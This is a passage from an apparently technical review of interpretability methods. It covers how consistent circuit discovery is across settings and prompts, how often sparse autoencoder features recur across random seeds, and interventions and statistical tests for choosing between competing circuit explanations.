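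Circuit size can also reverse the result of comparing discovered circuits with random ones. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the discovered circuits looked less consistent, with 73.2% of pairs disagreeing compared with 67.7% for random circuits. But a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP layer in the model, so all random circuits that large produce the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%.

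If the statement also leaves out size and names only the dominant layers, 27.1% of equal-sized pairs disagree. This figure may understate the disagreement, because the average includes 2,692 circuits of at least 5,000 edges, which can hardly disagree, for the same reason that large random circuits can't. When the statement includes size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagree at each size from 10 to 2,000 edges. The settings therefore affect what an analyst would report about the model, though by less than the 73.2% figure suggests.

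This is one preprint by a single author, and it has not been replicated. Mahale has preregistered a replication on a second model but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

### Whether different circuits do the same work

Two circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues, whose work on copying rare and common tokens is discussed above, tested this by repeating searches on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the search method, cut-off and ablation fixed. They ran three searches for each of four frequency ranges and a mixed condition, generating the prompts separately for each search.

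Searches within a single condition had a mean overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Searches from different conditions overlapped almost as much (0.76 and 0.37). Most of the apparent difference between rare and common tokens was therefore ordinary variation between searches. About nine in ten of the edges found in only one condition were found in only one of that condition's three searches.

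This variation made little difference to performance. On average, a circuit from one search did about as well on another search's prompts as on its own, with a performance ratio between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model. Makou and colleagues also took the edges common to all conditions and added the edges specific to one condition. This improved performance on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on that condition. A smaller repeat of the study on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

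The control experiment mentioned earlier shows how much circuits overlap when they implement different rules. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, then kept the six that learned both rules and relied on different components for each. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone.

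To see these differences, a researcher has to evaluate the exact circuit the search selected. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected connections carry their normal signals. In source-level evaluation, which is more common, a component with at least one selected connection keeps all its outgoing connections, so two circuits that connect the same components differently become identical. Source-level evaluation also makes incomplete circuits look complete. When Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

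The different circuits might all do the same work, so Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but after correction for the agreement expected from their accuracies, the agreement was only 0.015 out of a possible 1. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion is too strong. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were about 51% accurate, roughly chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits with chance accuracy will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism the network uses. Larger circuits were more accurate and still showed almost no agreement beyond chance, which is harder to attribute to guessing. But two faithful circuits could make different mistakes if they lack different minor edges, so different mistakes do not establish different mechanisms.

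The corresponding figure from Makou and colleagues is no more decisive. In all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits in those models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The transfer tests are better evidence that the circuits do the same work.

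Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from what they varied. Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and kept the settings, while Mahale changed mainly the settings. Where they overlap, their results are compatible. Mahale found that the sample of prompts hardly affects the final statement, and Makou and colleagues found that it changes the edges but not what the circuit can do. (Changing the structure of the prompts is another matter, discussed in a later section.)

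Neither study establishes whether circuits found under different *settings* perform the same function. Makou and colleagues made one check of this kind, using an EAP variant whose circuits had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60 with the originals. These circuits also showed no consistent advantage on the condition they came from, but they were far less accurate than the originals at equal size. A better test would take circuits of equal size that were found under different settings and all perform the task well, then check whether adding the edges unique to one improves the others.

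### Keeping the edges that return

Individual edges can be more consistent than whole circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran circuit discovery under many different settings and counted how often each edge appeared in the 330 resulting circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, whereas random circuits of similar size would have covered thousands. The circuits therefore left out mostly the same edges, but varied much more in which edges they included. Of those 464 edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and only a handful in more than 80%.

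The result depends heavily on how often an edge must return before a researcher keeps it. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while the edges common to most conditions recovered nearly all of it. A strict rule can fail because a network may have several routes that do the same job. If each search picks one of two equivalent routes at random, each route's edges appear in about half of the runs, and a researcher who keeps only edges found in 80% of runs will discard both routes.

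*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of vote into a guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs (for example, 95%) selected it, and excludes it if more than that share left it out. Otherwise it abstains, which also keeps the component out of the final circuit.

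The guarantee covers changes to the dataset. Suppose someone alters $r$ of the examples. A run can change only if at least one altered example survives the deletion, and the probability that none survives is $p^r$. The component's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$, and it keeps its majority as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad r \leq \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

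With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this allows one altered example. The true vote share is unknown, so the method estimates it from the 1,000 runs, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The proof shows only that the majority would not change, so a component that barely reached 95% could still drop to "abstain" after the alteration.

On GPT-2 small, the guarantees cover up to 59 altered examples, but this comes from deleting 99% of the data in each run. With 100 prompts per task, each run uses one prompt on average, so it is unsurprising that changing many prompts rarely alters the vote. We learn little from the guarantee about how a search on the full dataset would behave.

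The resulting circuits are still smaller than those from the ordinary search. On familiar prompts, they matched its perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges for IOI and 75% fewer for Greater-Than. In an image classifier, the components the method abstained on often responded to things that appear alongside the object, such as wrists in pictures of digital watches. A plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs also improved on a single search, but by less.

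Anani and colleagues report a mean overlap of 0.973 between circuits found with different seeds, which looks far better than the other figures in this section. They tested an image classifier, using 40 seeds for each of 100 categories, and the seeds change only which examples the 1,000 runs delete. The high overlap therefore means that 1,000 runs are enough to give a stable vote, not that individual searches agree or that a different search method would find the same circuit.

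### When the same wrong circuit returns

A circuit can return in every run and still be wrong, because repeating a biased search repeats the bias. Voting over the runs then makes the wrong circuit look more certain. GPT-2's overlap of 1.00 on subject-verb agreement may mean that the network has one clear circuit for the task, or that EAP makes the same mistake on every sample of prompts.

For example, in the Tracr network from the previous section, a search that replaces activations with their values from other inputs will discard the connection that carries token positions, whatever the prompts or the seed. It would return the same circuit each time, and that circuit would lack a connection the program uses.

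High accuracy does not rule out such errors. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the circuits of Anani and colleagues reached 94% accuracy, compared with 7% for the full network. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. The circuits also did not reproduce the network's behavior, since the network misclassified nearly all of these photographs.

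Changing the search method or the type of ablation can expose a bias that only some methods have. In the Tracr network, a search that set activations to zero would have kept the missing connection. But methods can share a bias, and when their results differ, repetition alone can't show which result is right.

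## Repeating feature learning to see which features return

Many explanations are built from SAE features instead of heads and neurons, and training an SAE also involves a random seed. Two researchers can train SAEs on the same activations and get different features, so they start with different candidate explanations before either searches for a circuit. They can check for this by retraining with other seeds, but the results are harder to compare than circuits are. The edges in GPT-2 stay the same from one circuit search to the next, but an SAE's features are in arbitrary order, so feature 512 in one run doesn't correspond to feature 512 in the next.

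### Matching the features of two runs

Each SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is on an input, and the decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually compare decoder vectors by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions have an average similarity of only about 0.035, ignoring sign. Matched vectors can still differ substantially, because at 0.7 only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

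A researcher must also decide how to pair features between runs. Nearest matching pairs each feature in the first run with the most similar feature in the second, so two features can share a match. One-to-one assignment uses each feature at most once and chooses the pairs that maximise total similarity. If features A and B in the first run both resemble feature X in the second and nothing else, nearest matching counts both as having returned, while one-to-one assignment counts only one.

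This choice has mattered little in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that the choice barely changed the share of matched features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules matched nearly identical sets of features, with an overlap of 0.978.

Requiring the encoder to match too makes a much bigger difference. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both match it to the same partner feature, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied a loose and a strict rule to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but fewer than 2% met the strict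 rule.

Decoder matches can still be meaningful. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether features with matching decoders in a small language model, Pythia-70M, were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

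### The reappearance probability of a feature

The share of features that two runs have in common doesn't tell a researcher which features to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimate a reappearance probability for each one. They choose one SAE as the anchor, train $N$ others with different seeds, and compute

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{N}$$

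Suppose a researcher trains ten SAEs and uses the first as the anchor. For three of the anchor's features, she records the similarity of the best match in each of the other nine SAEs.

| Feature | Best match in each of the nine other runs | $\hat{p}$ at threshold 0.7 | $\hat{p}$ at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all between 0.93 and 0.97 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| B | 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.74, 0.72, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.58 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
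| C | all between 0.21 and 0.45 | 0/9 = 0.00 | 0/9 = 0.00 |

The threshold doesn't change the estimates for A or C, but it halves the estimate for B. Ten runs are enough to tell A from C but not to make finer distinctions. A feature with a true probability of 0.85 would return in all nine runs about 23% of the time, and the researcher would then mistake it for one that always returns.

### How many features return

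Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. On an MLP layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,000 features shared 42%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of features still appeared in only one of the nine.

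Some of the features that did not return looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

The share of features that return depends heavily on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ most active features on each input and sets the rest to zero. The older ReLU type has no fixed limit, but training penalizes total activation. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies reported that over 90% of features in GPT-2 were shared. Those studies also used smaller dictionaries.

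In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, with about 60 features active per input, 81% of ReLU features returned in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% of TopK features. But the ReLU SAE captured less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. When both captured about 86%, the gap in return rates narrowed, with 76% of ReLU features and 62% of TopK features returning, and the ReLU SAE needed nearly three times as many active features.

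Letting more features be active at once reduces stability in TopK SAEs. In the same experiments, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable features from 62% to 50%. Lim and colleagues found a larger drop on Pythia-70M, from 64% at $k=64$ to 3% at $k=256$, though most features were hardly ever active at $k=256$.

Wider dictionaries also share a smaller proportion of their features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the output of Gemini's embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector.

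| Features in the SAE | $k$ | Matched in a second run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share falls, but the number of matched features rises from 470 to nearly 18,000. A researcher who picks a narrow SAE for its high percentage gives up thousands of features that would have returned. Differences in $k$ and in training per feature also contributed to the decline. The widest SAE had a larger $k$, and all three trained for the same number of steps, so each feature in the widest was active on about one thirty-second as many training examples as a feature in the narrowest. The SAEs were trained on embeddings of whole texts, so the percentages may not hold for activations inside a language model.

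Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never returned fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has trained for long enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched under the strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

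Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data will converge on the same features. One condition of the proof is that all the best possible SAEs have the same features, up to their order. If they don't, more data may not help, just as with circuits.

### What the stable features do

In the largest study of seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% fell between these cut-offs, although they describe this middle range as sparsely populated.

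To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, the researchers removed features from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They measured how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction still captured and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token with the reconstruction put back into it. Removing stable features did far more harm on both measures, even though fewer of them were removed.

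Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features often mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while descriptions of stable features more often mention phrases or grammatical roles.

The removal experiment is evidence only that individual unstable features contribute little to typical text, so it doesn't justify dropping them as noise. An explanation of how GPT-2 handles an unusual spelling might depend on them. Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable features have a shared structure that one-by-one matching can't detect.

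### A shared subspace with different axes

Imagine that two properties of the input vary within a plane. One SAE describes points in the plane with the axes $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$. Another, trained with a different seed, has axes rotated by 60 degrees: $f_1 = (0.50, 0.87)$ and $f_2 = (-0.87, 0.50)$. Both can reconstruct the point $(1, 3)$:

$$(1, 3) = 1\,e_1 + 3\,e_2 \approx 3.10\,f_1 + 0.63\,f_2$$

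The best match for $e_1$ in the second SAE has a similarity of 0.50, so $e_1$ does not count as having returned at the usual threshold. But both pairs of axes span the same plane, so a researcher who compared the planes would find perfect agreement.

Sparsity often determines which axes an SAE learns. If most inputs have only one of the two properties, their activations lie along two lines, and an SAE whose axes follow those lines can describe each of those inputs with one feature instead of two. If inputs usually mix the properties in varying proportions, that advantage disappears, and the learned axes can depend on the random seed.

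Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea by planting 100 features as directions in a 32-dimensional space. They spread 80 over the whole space, confined the other 20 to a single plane, and added up eight features to generate each activation. An SAE receives only the sum, and many combinations of directions in a plane have the same sum. The 80 spread-out features returned in nearly every run and matched the planted ones. The 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the region they occupied.

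GPT-2 showed a weaker version of this pattern. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. But the shared region is much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension (a count that gives less weight to directions the features barely use) was about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or 59% to 65%, compared with about 80% for stable features. Knowing that an unstable feature lies in this region therefore does little to narrow down its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their planted example shows only one way instability can arise, and that real models may have other causes.

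Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours returned more often than isolated ones, which fits poorly with the planted plane result. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave an SAE free to rotate its axes. Ranking features by crowding alone placed a stable feature above an unstable one about 82% of the time, and using six statistics from a single run raised this to 87%, so a researcher can partly predict stability without retraining. The activation check described earlier makes it unlikely that crowded features matched a neighbour by accident. The two studies can both be right, since 1,600 directions can share 450 dimensions without being close together. But twenty directions in one plane have to be crowded, so tight planes of this kind are probably not the main source of instability in the models Lim and colleagues examined.

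Peng and colleagues give conditions under which the axes are not arbitrary. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list of $M$, all combinations of $K$ features occur in sufficiently varied strengths, and no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. Then no other dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ can describe all the activations exactly, and any smaller dictionary that does so must use at least $2K$ features on some input. The planted plane fails the last condition, because any three directions in a plane can be combined to cancel out.

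So whether features are identifiable depends on how the network arranges them, and that arrangement is what the researcher wanted to find out. Peng and colleagues can test their theory only indirectly. The theory implies that SAEs recover the most common features first and that larger SAEs keep them. In their 4,096-feature Gemini SAE, 73% of the features had a match in every larger one. This is some evidence that those features are more than products of a particular run, though other theories could predict the same result.

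When the axes vary within a fixed subspace, a researcher can still claim that the network carries certain information in that subspace. She can test this by replacing the activations in the whole subspace, which gives the same result whichever axes an SAE learned. But she can no longer justify saying that a particular feature inside the subspace is a step in the algorithm.

### Attempts to make features more consistent

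Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely measure and report consistency. They propose a score that averages the similarity between matched features of two dictionaries, and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. On synthetic data with known features, the score tracked how well the SAEs had recovered those features.

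Reporting such a score would be better than reporting none, but very different sets of similarities can have the same average. A pair of SAEs scores 0.80 if 70% of features match perfectly and the other 30% have a similarity of 0.33, but also if every feature has a similarity of 0.80. At a threshold of 0.7, the first pair shares 70% of its features and the second shares all of them.

Jedryszek and Crook changed the training by adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights, a standard way to discourage needlessly complicated solutions. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the strictly shared portion of live features (those that training had not effectively switched off) rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at $k=40$, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook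 suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and the figures on width above make that plausible. They did not train an unpenalised SAE of the same reduced size, which would test this.

They also tested whether adding a feature's direction to the activations changed the model's text as expected. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, which would suggest that the surviving features are closer to what the model uses. However, the 13.0% leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower it to 8%.

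Gerasimov and colleagues took the features from many separately trained SAEs, merged near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one trained from scratch for the same time. The further training moved some of the selected features back towards less reproducible directions, presumably because this improved reconstruction.

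Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, tie each feature to reference points derived from the training data, so the result depends less on the random seed. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on language model activations, they could not get competitive reconstruction.

### When consistency is only a convention

Researchers can easily make features perfectly consistent without learning anything about the network. If everyone trains with seed 0, everyone gets the same dictionary. This has happened by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another group found that features matched well between layers.

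Principal component analysis (PCA), a less obvious case, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. It uses no seed and nearly always gives the same directions on the same data, apart from their signs. But PCA chooses these directions by variance, and a network need not compute with them.

A researcher can expose a convention by changing what it depends on. Peng and colleagues did this by fitting PCA and SAEs to different collections of text. At a threshold of 0.7, any two sets of PCA directions shared at most 15% of their members, and typically about 1%, while the SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. PCA would have scored better if only the seed had changed, but a larger share of the SAE features recurred when the text changed.

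An untrained network is another useful control, because a pure convention such as PCA would be just as repeatable there. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the stability they measured depends on something the model learned. (A later section returns to SAEs on random networks.)

Pooling gives better evidence than the other methods because each run found its features without access to the others, so the agreement existed before anyone selected for it. As with a vote over circuits, though, all the runs may share a bias. Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train several SAEs together and push them towards the same features. Agreement between those SAEs isn't independent support, because the training rewarded it. The consistency of archetypal SAEs depends partly on the reference points, so a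 researcher would need to derive new ones from different data before giving that consistency much weight.

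## Testing predictions about new interventions

Candidates that survive repetition can still disagree about experiments that nobody has run. A researcher can use such disagreements to choose between them:

1. Work out what each candidate implies about untried interventions, including interventions on the parts of the network it leaves out.
2. Find an intervention for which the predictions differ. This usually requires only the candidates, not the network.
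3. Write down both predictions, and how large a miss would count as failure.
4. Run the intervention on enough inputs to give the result a confidence interval.
5. Drop any candidate whose prediction failed, which may be both of them.

The third step matters because a researcher who sees the result first can usually reconcile it with the explanation she prefers.

### Separating two formulas for XOR

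The two ways of computing XOR from the start of this report are the OR formula, "(a or b) and not (a and b)", and the difference formula, "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". If both candidate explanations concern the same group of neurons, that group holds "a or b" under the OR formula and "a and not b" under the difference formula. In both cases, other neurons hold the remaining intermediate value.

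A researcher can overwrite the group's activations with those from another input, the source. With four inputs, there are sixteen combinations of original input and source. Each cell gives the OR formula's predicted output, then the difference formula's.

| Original input | Copied from (0, 0) | Copied from (0, 1) | Copied from (1, 0) | Copied from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
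| (0, 1) | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The two formulas predict different outputs for only six of the sixteen swaps. For example, both predict 1 after copying from (1, 0) into (0, 0), but they disagree after copying from (1, 1) into (0, 0), the example from the opening section. If the network runs the OR formula, a researcher who happened to test only the ten swaps on which the formulas agree would measure an IIA of 100% for both. Over all sixteen, the difference formula would score 62.5%.

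Two candidates can both pass every swap if they place their intermediate values in different neurons. This is probably what happened in the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, where two algorithms had perfect mappings. The researcher then has to work out what each candidate implies about the neurons that only the other one uses. If an explanation is supposed to be complete, overwriting the neurons outside it should not change the output.

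### Two subcircuits of one small network

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts by unruly abstractions on the forum LessWrong, applies progressively stronger tests to one case of tied explanations. The author trained an MLP with two small hidden layers to compute XOR from noisy inputs, then enumerated its subcircuits. Each numbered subcircuit is a choice of which neurons to keep. The same neurons can be connected in several ways, but the author at first kept as many connections as possible.

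Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and the series focuses on two of them, 34 and 44. With noise added to the inputs, every subcircuit sometimes disagreed with the full network, but this did not clearly distinguish 34 from 44. Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), did not distinguish them either. The author then retrained the network with almost no noise and found larger differences between subcircuits, but their ranking depended on the test. Subcircuit 44 tolerated noise better than subcircuit 47, while 47 did better on the distant inputs.

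Next, the author changed the values of individual neurons. Changing a neuron inside the subcircuit should affect the subcircuit's output and the full network's output in the same way. Changing a neuron outside the subcircuit should have little effect on the network's output.

| Neuron changed | To values in its normal range | To values far outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 matches the network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits pass |
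| Outside the subcircuit | Both pass | All subcircuits fail |

Subcircuit 34 had the best average across the four conditions, but the author did not find the gap convincing. The average is not very informative, since nearly every subcircuit got the same result in two of the four conditions.

The last set of tests treated a whole subcircuit as one component and everything else as its surroundings. Patching the subcircuit showed whether it was sufficient to restore the right answer and necessary to keep it. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on both. Patching the surroundings then showed whether they could restore the answer without the subcircuit and whether altering them would destroy it. Only subcircuit 34 had the best score on both tests of the surroundings.

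This settled which neurons to keep, but not which connections. The best ways of connecting the neurons in 34 all scored the same, including some where neither set of connections contained the other. The author suspects that tests on activations may be unable to narrow the choice further and plans to examine the weights.

The result is limited to one tiny network and, for the last tests, four inputs. We also have no independent evidence that 34 is correct. We know what XOR should output, but no mechanism was planted in the network, so nobody knows which neurons the correct explanation contains. Still, the tests that separated the candidates were on the neurons they left out, and many published circuits are tested much less on the neurons they leave out.

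### Testing what an explanation treats as irrelevant

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation's claims about which differences between inputs do not matter to each part of the network. The researcher replaces each part's activations with those from a random input that the explanation treats as equivalent for that part, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

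In the XOR example, under the OR formula, the group of neurons computes "a or b", which is 1 for (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Copying the group's activations from one of these inputs to another should therefore leave the output unchanged. If the network runs the difference formula instead, three of the six possible copies produce the wrong answer, and the OR formula fails.

Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, so an explanation can pass easily if it implies that too few inputs are equivalent. For example, if the explanation is that the group holds the exact pair (a, b), no two inputs are equivalent, so there is nothing to swap and the explanation passes automatically. IIA also includes swaps that should change the output, so it can catch some errors that scrubbing misses.

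Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar requirements into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's.
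- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

Researchers applied the tests to six known circuits, two of them from Tracr models. The six include the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
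|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's without much effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still far better than chance, since they were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

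Passing means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also does not account for how much the circuit's scores differ from the model's. A circuit passes if it scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half, but fails if it always scores slightly below the model.

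A researcher also should not drop a candidate explanation simply because it fails the independence test. If a network has two routes to the same answer, removing either leaves the other working, so an accurate description of one route would fail the test. The failure shows only that this route is not the whole mechanism.

### Patching a direction can create a new pathway

The interventions so far replace whole neurons or components, but researchers also patch single directions in activation space. If $h$ holds the activations in the current run, $h'$ those from another run, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

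$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even when the network does not normally use that direction. Their example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is $x$. The first activation varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

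Suppose a researcher patches from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction halfway between the first two activations. The activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, because the variation in the disconnected first activation makes the dormant second one nonzero. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if she had patched the third activation, which her patch left unchanged.

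They found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used an optimiser to search one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's margin for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the layer's whole activation increased the margin by 8%. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the margin by 140.7%, reversing the model's preference, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a comparable removal.

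Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. A layer's activations normally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so an accurate direction may well have a part that cannot affect the output. To show this, they applied the removal test to the third activation in the toy network, which the network uses to compute its output. After the removal, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by that standard the correct direction would be an illusion too.

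This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line it spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. With rescaling, the correct direction gives an output of 5 again, but so does the misleading one. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is more than the correct one gives. The removal test therefore can't identify the correct direction in the toy network with or without rescaling.

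Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component that shifts half the margin is significant, since three such components could change the answer.

The objection to the removal test is good, but it does not explain why patching one direction has an effect when patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, does not. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might hold two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to happen in so many layers. A researcher who finds a promising direction should also patch the whole component. If the effect disappears, she needs other evidence that the network uses the direction.

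### States that the network never reaches

The misleading patch puts the toy network in a state that no input produces, because the second activation is 0 for every input. Disqualifying every intervention that does this would be too strict, because almost any partial swap can combine values that never occur together. For example, patching the third activation from 5 into 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces, since the first and third activations are normally equal.

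The problem gets worse the further an intervention goes outside the normal range. In the XOR series, extreme values inside a subcircuit did not separate the candidates, probably because its neurons apply tanh, whose output barely changes once its input is large. Extreme values outside the subcircuit made every candidate fail, including the eventual winner. Neither result reveals much about how the network computes XOR on ordinary inputs.

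Researchers can often choose a less disruptive experiment. In the table of swaps, the OR formula reaches an impossible combination only when the source is (0, 0) and the original input is (1, 1), because no input makes "a or b" and "not both" false at the same time. The difference formula reaches one only when the source is (1, 0) and the original input is (0, 1). Neither swap separates the candidates, so a researcher can drop both without weakening the test. The remaining swaps might still produce unusual activations, since neurons can carry more than the value of one gate. The researcher should compare the patched activations with those from ordinary runs and report results inside and outside the normal range separately.

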